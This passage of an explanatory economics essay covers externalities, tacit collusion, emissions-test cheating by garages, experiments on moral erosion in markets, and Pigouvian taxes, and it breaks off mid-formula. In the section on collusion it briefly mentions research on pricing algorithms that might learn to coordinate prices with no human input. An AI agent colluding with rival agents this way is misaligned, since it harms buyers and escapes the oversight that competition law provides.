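# How competing firms push costs onto outsiders without colluding, and what this suggests about AI agents

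## What does it mean to push costs onto outsiders without colluding?

Competing firms can do serious harm to people outside their trade without planning it together. Suppose five paper mills, whose owners have never spoken to one another, sit on a river upstream of a town. Each mill releases a little waste. The river could carry away the waste from any one mill, but the waste from all five kills the fish and makes the water unfit to drink, so the town has to pay to build and run a treatment works.

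Economists call the town's loss an externality, which is a cost of some activity that falls on outsiders without compensation. Outsiders here are people who neither take part in the activity nor agreed to it. An externality can also be a benefit, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, but from here on the word means a cost. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), a primer for the International Monetary Fund, lists losses that pollution can cause, including a lower quality of life for a homeowner near a smokestack, higher medical bills, and lost tourism.

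Suppose a mill sells paper for $100 a ton, and the last ton it makes each day costs the owner $95 in wood, wages and power. That $95 is the private marginal cost, which is what the firm itself spends to make one more unit. If the waste from that ton also adds $20 to the town's water bill, the social marginal cost, which includes the harm to others, is $115. The owner makes the ton because the mill earns $5 on it, but the mill and the town together lose $15. Prices below social marginal cost are common. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a textbook unit, gives the example of fuel, whose low price leaves out the environmental cost of driving to work instead of taking the train.

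In 1918 the Manchester Air Pollution Advisory Board made an early attempt to measure such a gap by comparing the cost of the weekly wash in 100 working-class homes in smoky Manchester with the cost in 100 homes in Harrogate, a clean town. The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou quotes the result in *The Economics of Welfare*. Manchester households spent seven and a half old pence a week more on fuel and washing materials. Across a city of three quarters of a million people, that came to more than £290,000 a year, not counting the extra labour, and none of it appeared in a factory's accounts.

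Not all of that smoke was cost-shifting, though. Pigou noted that some smoke-preventing equipment would have paid for itself in saved fuel, but owners went without it out of ignorance and inertia. Abatement is economists' term for anything a firm does to reduce the harm per unit of output. The externality begins where further abatement would cost the owner more than it saves him, but would still benefit the city by more than it costs.

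### Agreement, tacit understanding and independent choice

All five mills could end up without filters in several ways, and a townsman could not tell which by looking at the river.

The owners might have met and agreed that none of them would fit one. That is the clearest form of collusion, which is any agreement or mutual understanding among rivals to act together.

Firms might also reach an understanding without meeting. The economist Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains how this works for prices. Under ordinary competition, each firm charges whatever earns it the most given what the others charge. All of them would earn more if all charged more, but a firm that raises its price alone loses its customers. Firms can sustain a high price through a rule such as charging it as long as everyone else has done so, and returning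 to the competitive price once anyone undercuts. If every firm follows this rule and expects the others to follow it, a firm that undercuts gains extra sales at first but earns lower profits afterwards. Harrington defines collusion by this scheme of reward and punishment rather than by the high price, since a government price floor would also produce a high price without collusion.

When a market has only a few sellers, they can coordinate prices simply because each expects the others to respond to what it does. A submission on oligopoly by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1999) describes a seller who, without any illegal agreement, never cuts its price because it foresees that rivals would match the cut. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) examines pricing programs that might also learn to coordinate, with no human input and no explicit agreement.

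Much of what an economist would call collusion is lawful in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, applies to agreements, and Harrington points out that judges care how firms came to their mutual understanding. Plaintiffs who win have almost always shown that the firms communicated overtly.

The remaining possibility is that each of the five mill owners looked at his own costs, saw that a filter is expensive and earns him nothing, and left it out. The FTC cautions that similar prices aren't necessarily a sign of collusion either, because they often result from normal market conditions, as with wheat.

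One way to tell independent choice from tacit understanding is to ask what a firm would do if it knew its rivals would never react. A firm in a tacit cartel would cut its price at once, because only the fear of retaliation had stopped it. The mill owner without a filter would still not install one. Firms push costs onto outsiders without colluding when each firm makes the harmful choice it would make even if its rivals would never react.

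So breaking up collusion does not help the town, and it might even make things worse. If the five owners formed a cartel and raised the price of paper to $120, they would sell less paper and, other things equal, put less waste in the river.

### Shared loss and outside harm

Sometimes the harm also falls on the people who cause it. Suppose five boats fish the same stock. An extra day at sea earns a skipper $100 but reduces the fleet's later catches by $150, or $30 per boat. Each skipper gains $70 by going out, so all five go. Each then earns $100 and loses $150, which leaves him $50 worse off than if they had all stayed in port.

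This is a shared loss, meaning harm that falls back on the rivals as a group, so all of them would gain from joint restraint. But in *The Principles of Political Economy*, the Victorian philosopher and economist Henry Sidgwick thought it rash to trust fishermen to keep voluntary rules about seasons and gear, however clear their common interest. The more fishermen hold back, the more the others can gain by not doing so.

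Shared losses also occur in advertising. Pigou describes two rivals who advertise equally hard against each other and end up with the customers they would have had if neither had advertised. He says that barristers, doctors and members of the London Stock Exchange had dealt with this by pledging not to advertise.

In the mill example, if all five owners give up their last ton of the day, each loses $5 and the town saves $100. The town gains four times what the owners lose together, but no owner has a financial reason to agree. Even if they met every week, trusted each other completely and inspected each other's drains, the river would stay as it was. This is outside harm, meaning harm that falls on outsiders, so the rivals as a group have no financial reason to stop it. Talk and trust might save a fishery, but they don't help the town. Somebody other than the mill owners has to supply the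 motive, through a tax, a lawsuit, a regulation or an offer of money.

When rivals share a loss, they may gain from joint restraint, but other people may have reason not to want it. Price competition, for example, is a shared loss for sellers. Harrington's competing firms "leave money on the table" that they could collect by raising prices together, and buyers benefit from the lower prices.

A single activity can cause both a shared loss and an outside harm. Longline boats trail thousands of baited hooks, which deplete the fish stock and also drown albatrosses and other seabirds that take the bait. The depleted stock is a shared loss for the fleet. The dead birds are an outside harm, borne by people ashore who run birdwatching trips or simply want the birds to exist (and by the birds, if one counts them). A pact among the skippers to fish fewer days would let the fish stock recover and also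 spare some birds, because fewer hooks would go into the water. But the pact would probably not extend to streamers that scare birds off the lines, since these cost money, take effort to use, and return the skippers little beyond the bait they save. We therefore have to classify each harm separately, rather than fishing as a whole.

### Harm through smoke and harm through prices

A sixth mill opens on the river and offers higher wages to attract workers, so the five older mills have to match them. If the older mills employ 200 people between them and the going wage rises by $20 a week, their owners lose $4,000 a week and their workers gain the same amount. This is a transfer from owners to workers, although it looks like an externality because the owners never agreed to it and nobody compensates them.

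When smoke dirties a laundry's sheets, the laundry has to wash them twice. The extra soap, coal and hours of work are used up, and no one else gains what the laundry loses. Economists call this kind of harm a technological externality, and harm through wages, rents or prices a pecuniary one. Lagueux's *Learning from the debate on externalities* traces how several economists, including Frank Knight and Jacob Viner, worked out the distinction between the 1920s and the 1940s and eventually stopped counting pecuniary externalities as social costs. When an expanding industry bids up the pay of people already at work, those people earn more, but society uses no more resources on the work they were already doing.

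Pigou had dealt with a practical version of the same issue. Some writers held that those who introduced new methods of production should compensate the owners of existing plant for its lost value, which would have meant railways compensating canals. Some towns that owned a gasworks delayed electric lighting to protect it. Pigou thought this reasoning was a fallacy, and his proof can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose the gasworks spends $6 in running costs on a unit of light that sells for $10. Electricity replaces gas for that unit only if a supplier can provide it for less than $6, all costs included. Suppose it costs $5 and competition brings the price down to that. The gasworks loses its $4 margin, but the customer saves $5, so the $4 is not a net loss to society.

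The argument is sound if we assume that people can borrow, insure and trade to make any adjustment that would benefit them. When some of those markets don't exist, which economists call incomplete markets, a change in prices can reduce real output. Suppose many indebted farmers sell land in the same bad year. The price of land drops, their neighbours' land no longer covers their loans, and banks close farms that were viable. No seller takes this into account. Buyers gain from the cheaper land, but nobody gets the harvests that the closed farms would have grown.

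Poverty can have a similar effect. Sidgwick observed that people who have no capital and cannot raise any will miss worthwhile investments. He added that low wages can keep a depressed class of workers inefficient, which hurts the whole community, even though no single employer would profit from paying them more. A tenant may be in this position when a richer firm moves into her district and drives up her rent. Her landlord gains the extra rent, but if she cannot afford to move or retrain, nobody gets the better work she might have done elsewhere.

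She could also complain that a dollar matters more to her than to the landlord. That complaint is about fairness, and it holds even if the gains and losses cancel out. Pigou took such complaints seriously. Medema (2020), in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*, reads him as saying that a gain in output made at the expense of the poor could reduce welfare overall.

### Where the idea came from

Economists wrote about these harms long before they settled on a term for them. Medema (2007), in *The Hesitant Hand*, starts the modern story with John Stuart Mill, who held that an act which does definite damage to others leaves "the province of liberty" and becomes a matter for morality or law, though he did not conclude that government should always intervene. Sidgwick added cases in which private and public gain differ, such as a lighthouse whose owner cannot easily charge passing ships. Alfred Marshall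 supplied some of the vocabulary in 1890 with "external economies", his term for savings that come from the growth of a whole industry rather than from the actions of a single firm.

Pigou combined these ideas, first in 1912 and then in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. He described a case in which one person serves another for payment and incidentally harms third parties, who cannot enforce compensation. He argued that the contract between buyer and seller cannot fix this because the injured people are not party to it, so he looked to the state and its taxes for a remedy. He also separated effects on people who make the same product from effects on people who do not. This distinction is close to the one between shared loss and outside harm, but when he discussed fellow producers, he wrote about how costs change as an industry grows and hardly about rivals wearing out a common resource.

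Medema found virtually no discussion of Pigou's examples of smoke and lighthouses in the journals between 1920 and the mid-1950s, and the leading treatises of the period mostly mentioned such effects only to assume them away. The noun "externality" dates only from the 1950s, and Lagueux credits it, with some hesitation, to Paul Samuelson. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow still complained that nobody had given it a clear general definition.

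Ronald Coase (1960) made the best-known objection to Pigou's view in *The Problem of Social Cost*. He wrote that economists ask how to restrain A from harming B but overlook that sparing B harms A. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, and giving the doctor quiet means making fewer sweets. In another, a stream is polluted, and he asks whether the lost fish are worth more or less than the goods the pollution makes possible. The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) illustrates the point with a town that has a boat launch, a water treatment works and a paper mill on the same river.

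Coase is right that the harm runs both ways, as the example of the mills shows. The last ton of the day earns its owner $5 and costs the town $20, so the two sides together are better off without it. But an earlier ton, which costs only $60 to make, earns the owner $40 and does the same $20 of damage. Stopping that ton to protect the town would do more harm than good, so the best state of the river is probably not a perfectly clean one. Even so, the owner's accounts leave out the town's loss. An owner who neither pays the town for polluting its water nor accepts money from it to produce less will make both tons.

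## Why do rivals who never confer cause the harm together?

A mill owner who leaves the town's loss out of his accounts may be a decent man. His profit depends on prices and costs, and an example of a small market with round numbers shows how these lead him and his rivals to do the same harm without conferring.

Suppose several firms make an identical product. If they sell Q units in total, the price is 120 minus Q, so 30 units would sell at 90 each. Each unit costs its maker 20 and does 40 of damage to outsiders, which makes the social marginal cost 60. Another unit is worth making only if some buyer values it at more than 60. The price falls to 60 when output reaches 60, so 60 units is the best output for firms, buyers and outsiders combined.

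The firms have no reason to aim for 60. In a standard model that goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838, each firm chooses how much to make and treats its rivals' output as given. If the rivals make R units in total and a firm makes q, each unit sells for 120 − R − q and costs the firm 20. Its profit is therefore q × (100 − R − q), which is largest when q is half of 100 − R. With n identical firms, each makes 100/(n+1) units, for a total of 100n/(n+1).

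Firms leave the 40 of damage out of that calculation unless a tax or a court makes them count it. Without that, each firm would produce just as much if the damage were 4 or 400. The firms also have no tacit understanding, because none of them expects its rivals to react.

The table shows what happens as the number of firms grows. Total welfare, 60Q − Q²/2, is what the units are worth to buyers minus the cost of making them and the damage they do.

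| Firms | Output | Price | Damage to outsiders | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 70 | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| Two | 66.7 | 53.3 | 2,667 | 1,778 |
| Four | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| Very many | nearly 100 | just above 20 | nearly 4,000 | about 1,000 |
| Best for everyone | 60 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,800 |

If four competing firms formed a cartel, output would drop from 80 to 50. Outsiders would suffer 1,200 less damage, the owners would earn 900 more, and buyers would lose 1,950, for a net gain of 150. So the absence of collusion doesn't protect anyone from this kind of harm.

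A cartel does less damage to the river only because it holds back sales to raise the price, and it would hold them back just as far if the product were harmless. With damage of 10 a unit instead of 40, the best output would be 90, and the cartel's 50 units would give welfare of 3,250, against about 4,000 with very many firms. In this market, one firm gives higher welfare than very many only when the damage exceeds 25 a unit. Firms can also collude on something other than sales. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks that hold the fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more room for luggage, which buyers like, but the cars then used less fluid per mile and gave off more nitrogen oxides.

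### A filter that nobody fits

Suppose a filter removes all the damage at a cost of 10 a unit, which is worthwhile because it avoids 40 of harm. If every firm fits one, a unit costs 30 and harms nobody, the best output is 90, and welfare is 4,050. That is more than twice the 1,800 possible without filters, so most of society's potential gain comes from cleaner production and only a little from making less.

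Whether any firm fits the filter depends on how the firms compete. Suppose they compete on price, and buyers can't tell the products apart, so they choose the cheapest. Competition then pushes the price down to 20. If only one firm fits the filter, it has to charge at least 30 and loses all its customers. Its rivals make the units it used to make, so the damage to outsiders stays at 4,000.

If a law made every firm fit the filter, the price would rise to 30 and buyers would be 950 worse off, while outsiders would be 4,000 better off. The owners would do about as well as before, since this kind of competition leaves them almost nothing above their costs either way. Perhaps this is why some firms accept a rule that applies to their whole industry when none of them would take the same step alone.

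Competition on quantity is less harsh on a firm that fits the filter. Suppose one of the four firms that make 20 units and earn 400 each does so. It cuts its output to 12 units and its profit falls to 144, while each of the other three expands to 22 units and earns 484. The filtered firm used to do 800 of damage and now does none, but its rivals' six extra units do another 240, which cancels 30% of the benefit. The filtered firm survives here, but with nine unfiltered rivals instead of three, it would sell nothing.

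A monopolist can most easily afford to act on good intentions. Fitting the filter would cut its profit from 2,500 to 2,025, so an owner with a conscience could fit it and still make money, though one without a conscience would not. The monopolist in the table does less damage than four firms because it sells less, not because it takes more care.

Loyal customers, like high margins, can keep a filtered firm in business. If some buyers will pay 10 extra for the clean product, the firm can survive by selling to them even under fierce price competition. Each buyer who switches also makes the unfiltered firms produce one unit fewer, which the lone firm could not do. But buyers have to care about people they may never meet, and they have to know which product is clean, so a visible brand matters. A company with its name on the packet may lose sales when a newspaper photographs the dead fish, whereas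 the anonymous mill that supplies its pulp probably won't.

There is some evidence that such buyers exist. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman) summarises laboratory work by Bartling, Weber and Yao in which fair and unfair products both survived in the same market. Swiss participants chose the fair product about 14 percentage points less often in the market than when they decided individually, though this difference did not hold up in every version of the analysis.

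### Garages that compete to pass dirty cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emission controls and fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage therefore can't compete on price, but it can attract customers by passing cars that ought to fail. The driver avoids a repair bill and the garage keeps a customer whose servicing may bring in more than $2,000 a year, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say.

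Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million of these tests, from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and counted the other garages within a fifth of a mile of each. Each additional garage nearby was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars fail, so this increase amounts to about one extra pass for every hundred failing cars. The estimate rose to 0.09 points once they controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

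Garages might cluster in places where people look after their cars, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where a garage had little to gain by being lenient. Some garages, such as a police department's, test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. Owners of luxury cars are less inclined to switch garages, and the effect of competition on tests of their cars was close to zero.

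A change in the testing rules helps separate cheating from innocent explanations. A mechanic can wipe a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but the car's computer then shows some self-checks as unfinished. The rules allowed two unfinished checks in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one in later cars, which made the trick much harder. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for the effect to disappear starting with model year 2001.

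New garages responded about three times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did (0.22 points per rival against 0.07). Two in five new garages closed within their first year, so, much like the filtered firm with nine rivals, they had no profit margin to give up by acting on their scruples.

Even so, the number of nearby rivals can account for only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older kind of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. The average test in the New York data took place at a garage with 1.6 rivals close by, and an effect of one car in a hundred per rival is far too small to explain even the 20%. Much of the leniency would presumably exist without any rivals close by, though a garage half a mile away is also a competitor. The fixed price matters too.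 Garages that can compete on price may have less need to compete on leniency, or they may compete on both.

A study of carmakers also found more emissions cheating where competition was fiercer. The study, described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, combined data on cars' real emissions on the road, their prices, the strictness of the standards and the number of close substitutes for each model.

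### Does competition wear down conscience?

In the market in the worked example, the harm would happen even if everyone had a sound conscience. But competition might also make people mind the harm less. Economists have tried to test this in the laboratory, and the results are much less clear-cut than the theory.

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) ran an experiment with surplus laboratory mice that would die unless a participant saved them. Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split €20. They received the money only if they agreed on a split, in which case the mouse died. About 46% of those who decided alone were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less, compared with 72% of the sellers in the pairs. In a bigger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76%, according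 to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, thought that the people deciding alone were the ones in a typical market, not the haggling pairs, because most shoppers face a fixed price and take it or leave it. They also compared the share of mice that died, which was 45.9% when people decided alone and 47.7% in the pairs, practically no difference.

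Falk and Szech argued that this was still a bad result for markets, because a deal needs two willing people. If 45.9% of people are willing, both people in a pair should be willing only about 21% of the time. Breyer and Weimann replied that a deal can happen even when one person would refuse €10, because a partner who would settle for €5 can offer that person €15. They are right about that, so 21% is too low a benchmark. But we can't work out the right one from the 45.9% alone, because it depends on how many such pairs there were.

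A later experiment cast more doubt on the original claim. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people deciding alone had decided once, while the pairs had bargained for ten rounds. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India, and varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Repeating the original comparison gave almost the original result, 41% outside the market and 75% inside it. With one round in both settings, the figures were 41.2% and 41.8%. With ten rounds, they were 69.4% and 74.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

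Repetition produced the effect, partly because both teams classified each participant by the lowest sum he accepted in any round. Ten rounds therefore gave him ten chances to accept a low sum. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median round instead, the figures were 57.1% outside the market and 56.6% inside it.

Either person in a bargaining pair can save the mouse by refusing to trade, but an owner who fits a filter prevents no harm, because a rival takes over his customers. Ziegler and colleagues (2024) built experimental markets that differed in whether one person's refusal could make a difference. Every trade earned the traders money and cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market each person could trade a single unit, and in another, scaled up to match, each could trade three. In both, a person who held back usually reduced the total number of trades. In a third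 market any trader could serve everybody, so holding back did not reduce the total.

In the single-unit market, 16% of people tried to make trades that earned them a tiny sum and did comparatively large harm. The share was 32% where each person could trade three units, and 83% where anyone could be replaced. Trading in that last market was statistically indistinguishable from what completely selfish people would have done.

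Ziegler and colleagues got the same result when they ran the market again with people whose scruples, measured beforehand, were all close to average. This suggests that the result didn't depend on a few unscrupulous traders taking over. When asked how socially appropriate such trades were, participants disapproved about equally after all the markets. Apparently most people still thought the trade was wrong but made it anyway.

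In the vaccine experiment, most people broke a social norm, which seems to conflict with an earlier finding about the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will". Bartling and Özdemir (2017), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, reported that people used the excuse when no social norm covered the selfish act, but not when a norm condemned it. In the version published in 2023, they concluded only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

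*Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) examined this conflict in a survey of 2,414 Germans. In one question, participants chose between a flight from Munich to Paris, at €85 and 180 kg of carbon dioxide, and a train at €110 and 24 kg. For a fifth of the participants, one of their choices had real consequences, either cash for them or a donation to cut emissions. Some participants read a reminder that someone else might take the seat if they did not, and others read that the seat might stay empty. Both reminders led more people to pick the dirtier option, and the one about the empty seat had the larger effect. People who had read the reminders also thought that selfish choices were more common and more acceptable, so the norm itself seems to have shifted a little. These results were preliminary, but *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann,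 2026) reports the same pattern in the finished study.

Holzmann also ran a market in which either one buyer decided how much to buy or two buyers shared the decision. Total emissions were higher with two, apparently because when one buyer held back, the other bought what was left, and not because buyers expected this and gave up on holding back. Much the same happens in the worked market, where rivals' extra output undoes part of one firm's restraint whatever anyone believes.

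Each team behind these experiments picked its own set-up, and another reasonable set-up might have given a different answer. To measure how serious this problem is, Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and assigned 18,123 people at random among the designs (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023). In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competitive version earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. When pooled, the experiments showed a negative effect of competition of a little under a tenth of a standard deviation, about half the size that researchers usually call small.

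The designs gave very different results. By the study's strict standard, four showed a clear negative effect and one showed a clear positive effect. The half that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that a single design picked at random could show anything from a moderate harmful effect to a fairly small beneficial one, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the mouse or vaccine results. Medical Xpress (2023) carried a further analysis by one of the teams, in which only the losers of a number-guessing contest became more dishonest. That would fit the struggling new garages, but nobody had yet replicated it.

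About half of the 45 designs measured cheating, and most of the rest measured donations or generosity to other players. In the three that Huber and colleagues describe in detail, nobody else does the selfish thing when a participant refrains. So the designs tested whether competing makes a person behave worse, and it seems to do so only slightly, if at all. The vaccine experiment tested what people do when their own restraint is futile, and the effect was very large. If both results hold, an industry can be harmful even if its people are no worse than those in any other, as long as it has enough rivals to make one firm's restraint pointless.

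### When competition reduces the harm

Some ways of cutting harm also cut costs, and competition spreads these quickly. Suppose a new furnace burns less fuel, so that each unit costs 15 to make instead of 20 and causes 20 of damage instead of 40. Under price competition, the first firm to install it can undercut the others, who must then install it too or close. Output rises to 105, but total damage falls from nearly 4,000 to 2,100. A monopolist would also gain from the furnace, but he could neglect it and stay in business, like the factory owners in Pigou's day who went without smoke-saving equipment that would have paid for itself.

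Competition drives out the firms with the highest costs, which are not always the ones that do the most damage. It can reduce pollution by closing an old plant that wastes fuel, but it can also close a mill whose filter makes its costs higher than those of a mill without one.

There is evidence that competition can discipline firms more directly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes a study in which companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only when they faced strong competition, presumably because their customers could buy elsewhere.

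This finding may be compatible with the one from New York, though they look like opposites. A worker who gets hurt can quit, and a customer who feels cheated can buy elsewhere, so a firm with many rivals has good reason to look after both. The people breathing exhaust beside a New York road can't respond in either way, because they don't work at the garage or buy anything from it. The garage's customers, meanwhile, were asking for the violation. Competition makes a firm more attentive to the people it deals with, and whether that helps outsiders depends on whether those people care about them.

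Lobbying gives a further reason to worry about monopolies. Suppose a legislature considers a law requiring every firm in the example market to fit the filter. The law would cost a monopolist 475 in profit, so it would spend up to that much to defeat it. Four firms competing on quantity would lose 76 each, or 304 in total. They would also want the law to fail because, unlike skippers who share a fish stock, they would gain nothing by all fitting filters. But each would prefer that the other three paid for the campaign. Firms competing on price would lose almost nothing and might not lobby.

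A trade association can collect the money from all four rivals, so the monopolist's advantage is not certain. The advantage could still matter a great deal. If the monopolist defeats the law and the four rivals don't, the monopolist sells 50 units and does 2,000 of damage, while the rivals sell 72 units and do none.

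## How does a tax on the harm work?

A law that requires every firm to fit a filter works only if the legislature knows that the filter exists and is worth the money. A tax on the waste changes what each choice costs the owners and lets them judge whether a filter is worth buying. Pigou's examples of taxes on harmful activities included the special taxes on alcohol and the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads that motor cars wore out. Economists now use the term "Pigouvian tax" for a charge on each unit of harm, set equal to the damage that one more unit does to others.

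The rule follows from comparing where a firm stops producing with where it ought to stop. A small competing firm keeps going until the price only just covers the cost of its next unit. If it also owes a tax of t on each unit, it stops where

price = private marginal cost + t

For everyone together, output should stop where the price equals the social marginal cost, that is, where

price = private marginal cost + harm to others from one more unit

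The two conditions are the same when t equals the harm from one more unit. *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities* (Carlton and Loury, 1980) proves that such a tax always exists for an industry with a fixed number of identical firms.

In the example market, the price is 120 minus the quantity sold, and each unit costs 20 to make and does 40 of harm. With very many firms, a tax of 40 a unit raises the price to 60. Buyers then take 60 units instead of nearly 100, and total welfare rises from about 1,000 to 1,800, the highest possible without a filter.

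The gain is much larger when a filter is available, because an owner can spend 10 a unit to avoid a tax of 40. The first firm to fit one no longer loses its customers. Its costs are 30 a unit and its rivals' are 60, so they have to fit filters too or close. The outcome is the same as under a law requiring filters, with welfare of 4,050, and the treasury collects nothing.

For this to happen, the tax has to fall on the waste. A tax of 40 on each unit of the product would cost a firm with a filter as much as a firm without one, so no firm would fit one and welfare would stay at 1,800. In *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, Plott noticed that Pigou and later writers had assumed a tax on the product, and argued that this assumption was wrong except under rather restrictive conditions.

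### Why the rivals need not agree

Ten is less than 40 however many other owners have filters, so an owner facing the tax doesn't need to know his rivals' plans, trust their promises or care about the town.

A tax on the harm also works when the firms harm one another. In the fishing example, an extra day at sea gained a skipper $70 and cost the other four boats $30 each. A tax equal to that harm, $120 a day, turns his gain into a loss of $50, so he stays in port even if he expects the other four to go out. Such a tax works just as well on the mill owners, who have no common interest in restraint.

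### When the polluter already sells too little

James Buchanan raised an objection to such a tax in 1969, which Cropper and Oates (1992) explain in their survey, *Environmental Economics*. A monopolist holds back output to keep the price up, and a tax on its waste makes it hold back even more. In the example market without a filter, a monopolist sells 50 units when the best output is 60. A tax of 40 cuts its output to 30, and welfare falls from 1,750 to 1,350. Outsiders suffer 800 less damage, but buyers lose 800, and the owner loses 400 more than the treasury collects.

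With n firms competing on quantity, output under a tax of t is n(100 − t)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to 60 gives the right tax:

t = 100 − 60(n + 1)/n

For four firms, the right tax is 25. They then sell 60 units at a price of 60, and after 20 in costs and 25 in tax they keep a margin of 15 on each unit. That margin raises the price just as a tax would, so the tax has to supply only 25 of the 40 by which the price should exceed costs. For two firms, the right tax is 10. For a monopolist it is minus 20, so the government should pay the owner 20 for every unit of pollution. Dwight Lee and Andy Barnett worked out the general rule.

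| Firms | Right tax if no filter exists | Welfare, no tax | Welfare, tax of 40, no filter exists | Welfare, tax of 40, filter available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −20 | 1,750 | 1,350 | 3,038 |
| Two | 10 | 1,778 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Four | 25 | 1,600 | 1,728 | 3,888 |
| Very many | 40 | about 1,000 | 1,800 | 4,050 |

Without a filter, the full tax of 40 lowers welfare when there are one or two firms, makes no difference with three, and raises welfare with four or more. If each unit did more than about 67 of harm, taxing even a monopolist in full would raise welfare. Goel and Hsieh (1997) similarly found in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare* that these taxes can still be useful under monopoly if the distortion from market power is small.

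The best reply to Buchanan is in the last column of the table. If the filter is available, even the monopolist installs it to avoid the tax. He sells 45 units, fewer than before, but they harm nobody, and welfare rises from 1,750 to about 3,038. Lowering the tax to allow for market power could lose this gain. Two firms facing a tax of 10 would save nothing by installing a filter that costs 10, and a monopolist who received 20 for each unit of pollution would have good reason to keep polluting.

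In principle, the government could correct both faults by taxing the waste and subsidising the product. Without a filter, it would have to charge the monopolist 40 a unit for pollution and pay him 60 a unit for selling more. It is hard to imagine any legislature approving that. Cropper and Oates doubt that environmental regulators would have the authority or the inclination to do it. They cite estimates by Oates and Diana Strassmann that the gains from less pollution will typically far exceed the losses from lower output, so a regulator can reasonably ignore those losses. Buchanan's objection seems strongest where a firm can pollute less only by producing less.

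### What the authority has to know

The example assumes that the harm is 40 a unit. A real authority has to estimate it, and Baumol and Oates (1971) doubted in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* that it generally could. There are too many harmful activities and too many people affected, and much of the damage is to health or to the look of a place, which is hard to value in money.

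The authority would also need to know how much damage a factory would do with the right smoke controls, which it cannot learn by measuring today's damage. Suppose, in their example, that the factory's next unit of output does 50 cents of damage now but would do only 20 cents with those controls. The correct tax is 20 cents, because a tax of 50 cents would make the owner cut back too far.

A regulator could base the tax on today's damage and revise it as the pollution changes, but this might settle at the wrong level of pollution. If a river is so foul that every fish is already dead, one more ton of waste does almost no further harm. A tax equal to the damage from the last ton would then be close to zero, and the river would stay dead even if restoring it were well worth the cost. Baumol and David Bradford showed that any sufficiently strong externality can create several resting points like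 this, with no simple rule for finding the best one.

The harm also depends on where the waste is released. A ton released just above the town's water intake does more harm than a ton released below it, so a uniform tax charges the mill above the intake too little and the mill below it too much. And someone has to measure what each mill releases. A meter might be enough if the waste leaves through a pipe, but *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives the example of an open-pit mine whose waste seeps through the ground into nearby streams. An inspector could hardly measure that waste, but could easily check whether the mine had installed the required equipment.

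Collecting the tax also costs money. Polinsky and Shavell (1982), in *Pigouvian Taxation with Administrative Costs*, found that these costs can make the best tax higher or lower than the harm, depending on who pays them and whether they vary with the number of firms or with the tax revenue.

### A price or a limit?

The authority could limit the amount of pollution instead of setting a price on it. One way is to issue tradable permits. Each permit lets its holder emit a fixed quantity, and firms may sell permits to one another. With full knowledge, a tax and permits give the same results. If the authority in the example market issued permits for 60 units, very many competing firms would bid the permit price up to 40, which is the right tax.

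The two methods give different results when the authority doesn't know how much cleanup costs firms. Suppose the authority expects the cost of removing a ton of waste from a river to rise by $1 with each ton, so that the 50th ton costs $50. Its estimate is equally likely to be $20 too high or $20 too low, and only the mill owner will find out which. Removing the 50th ton is also worth $50 to the town. The authority can order the mill to remove 50 tons, or it can charge $50 for each ton left in the water.

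If removing each ton is worth $50 to the town, the charge leads the owner to remove the right amount, which is 30 tons if his costs are high and 70 if they are low. The order makes him remove 20 tons too many in the first case and 20 too few in the second, wasting $200 either way.

Now suppose the value of removing another ton falls by $3 with each ton removed. The right amount to remove is then 45 tons if costs are high and 55 if they are low. The order to remove 50 tons is off by 5 tons either way and wastes $50. Under the charge, firms still remove 30 or 70 tons, which is off by 15 and wastes $450.

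Weitzman's rule covers both cases. Let the cost of the next ton rise by c with each ton, let its value fall by b, and let s² be the variance of the authority's error about costs, which is 400 here. On average, the tax beats the limit by

s²(c − b)/2c²

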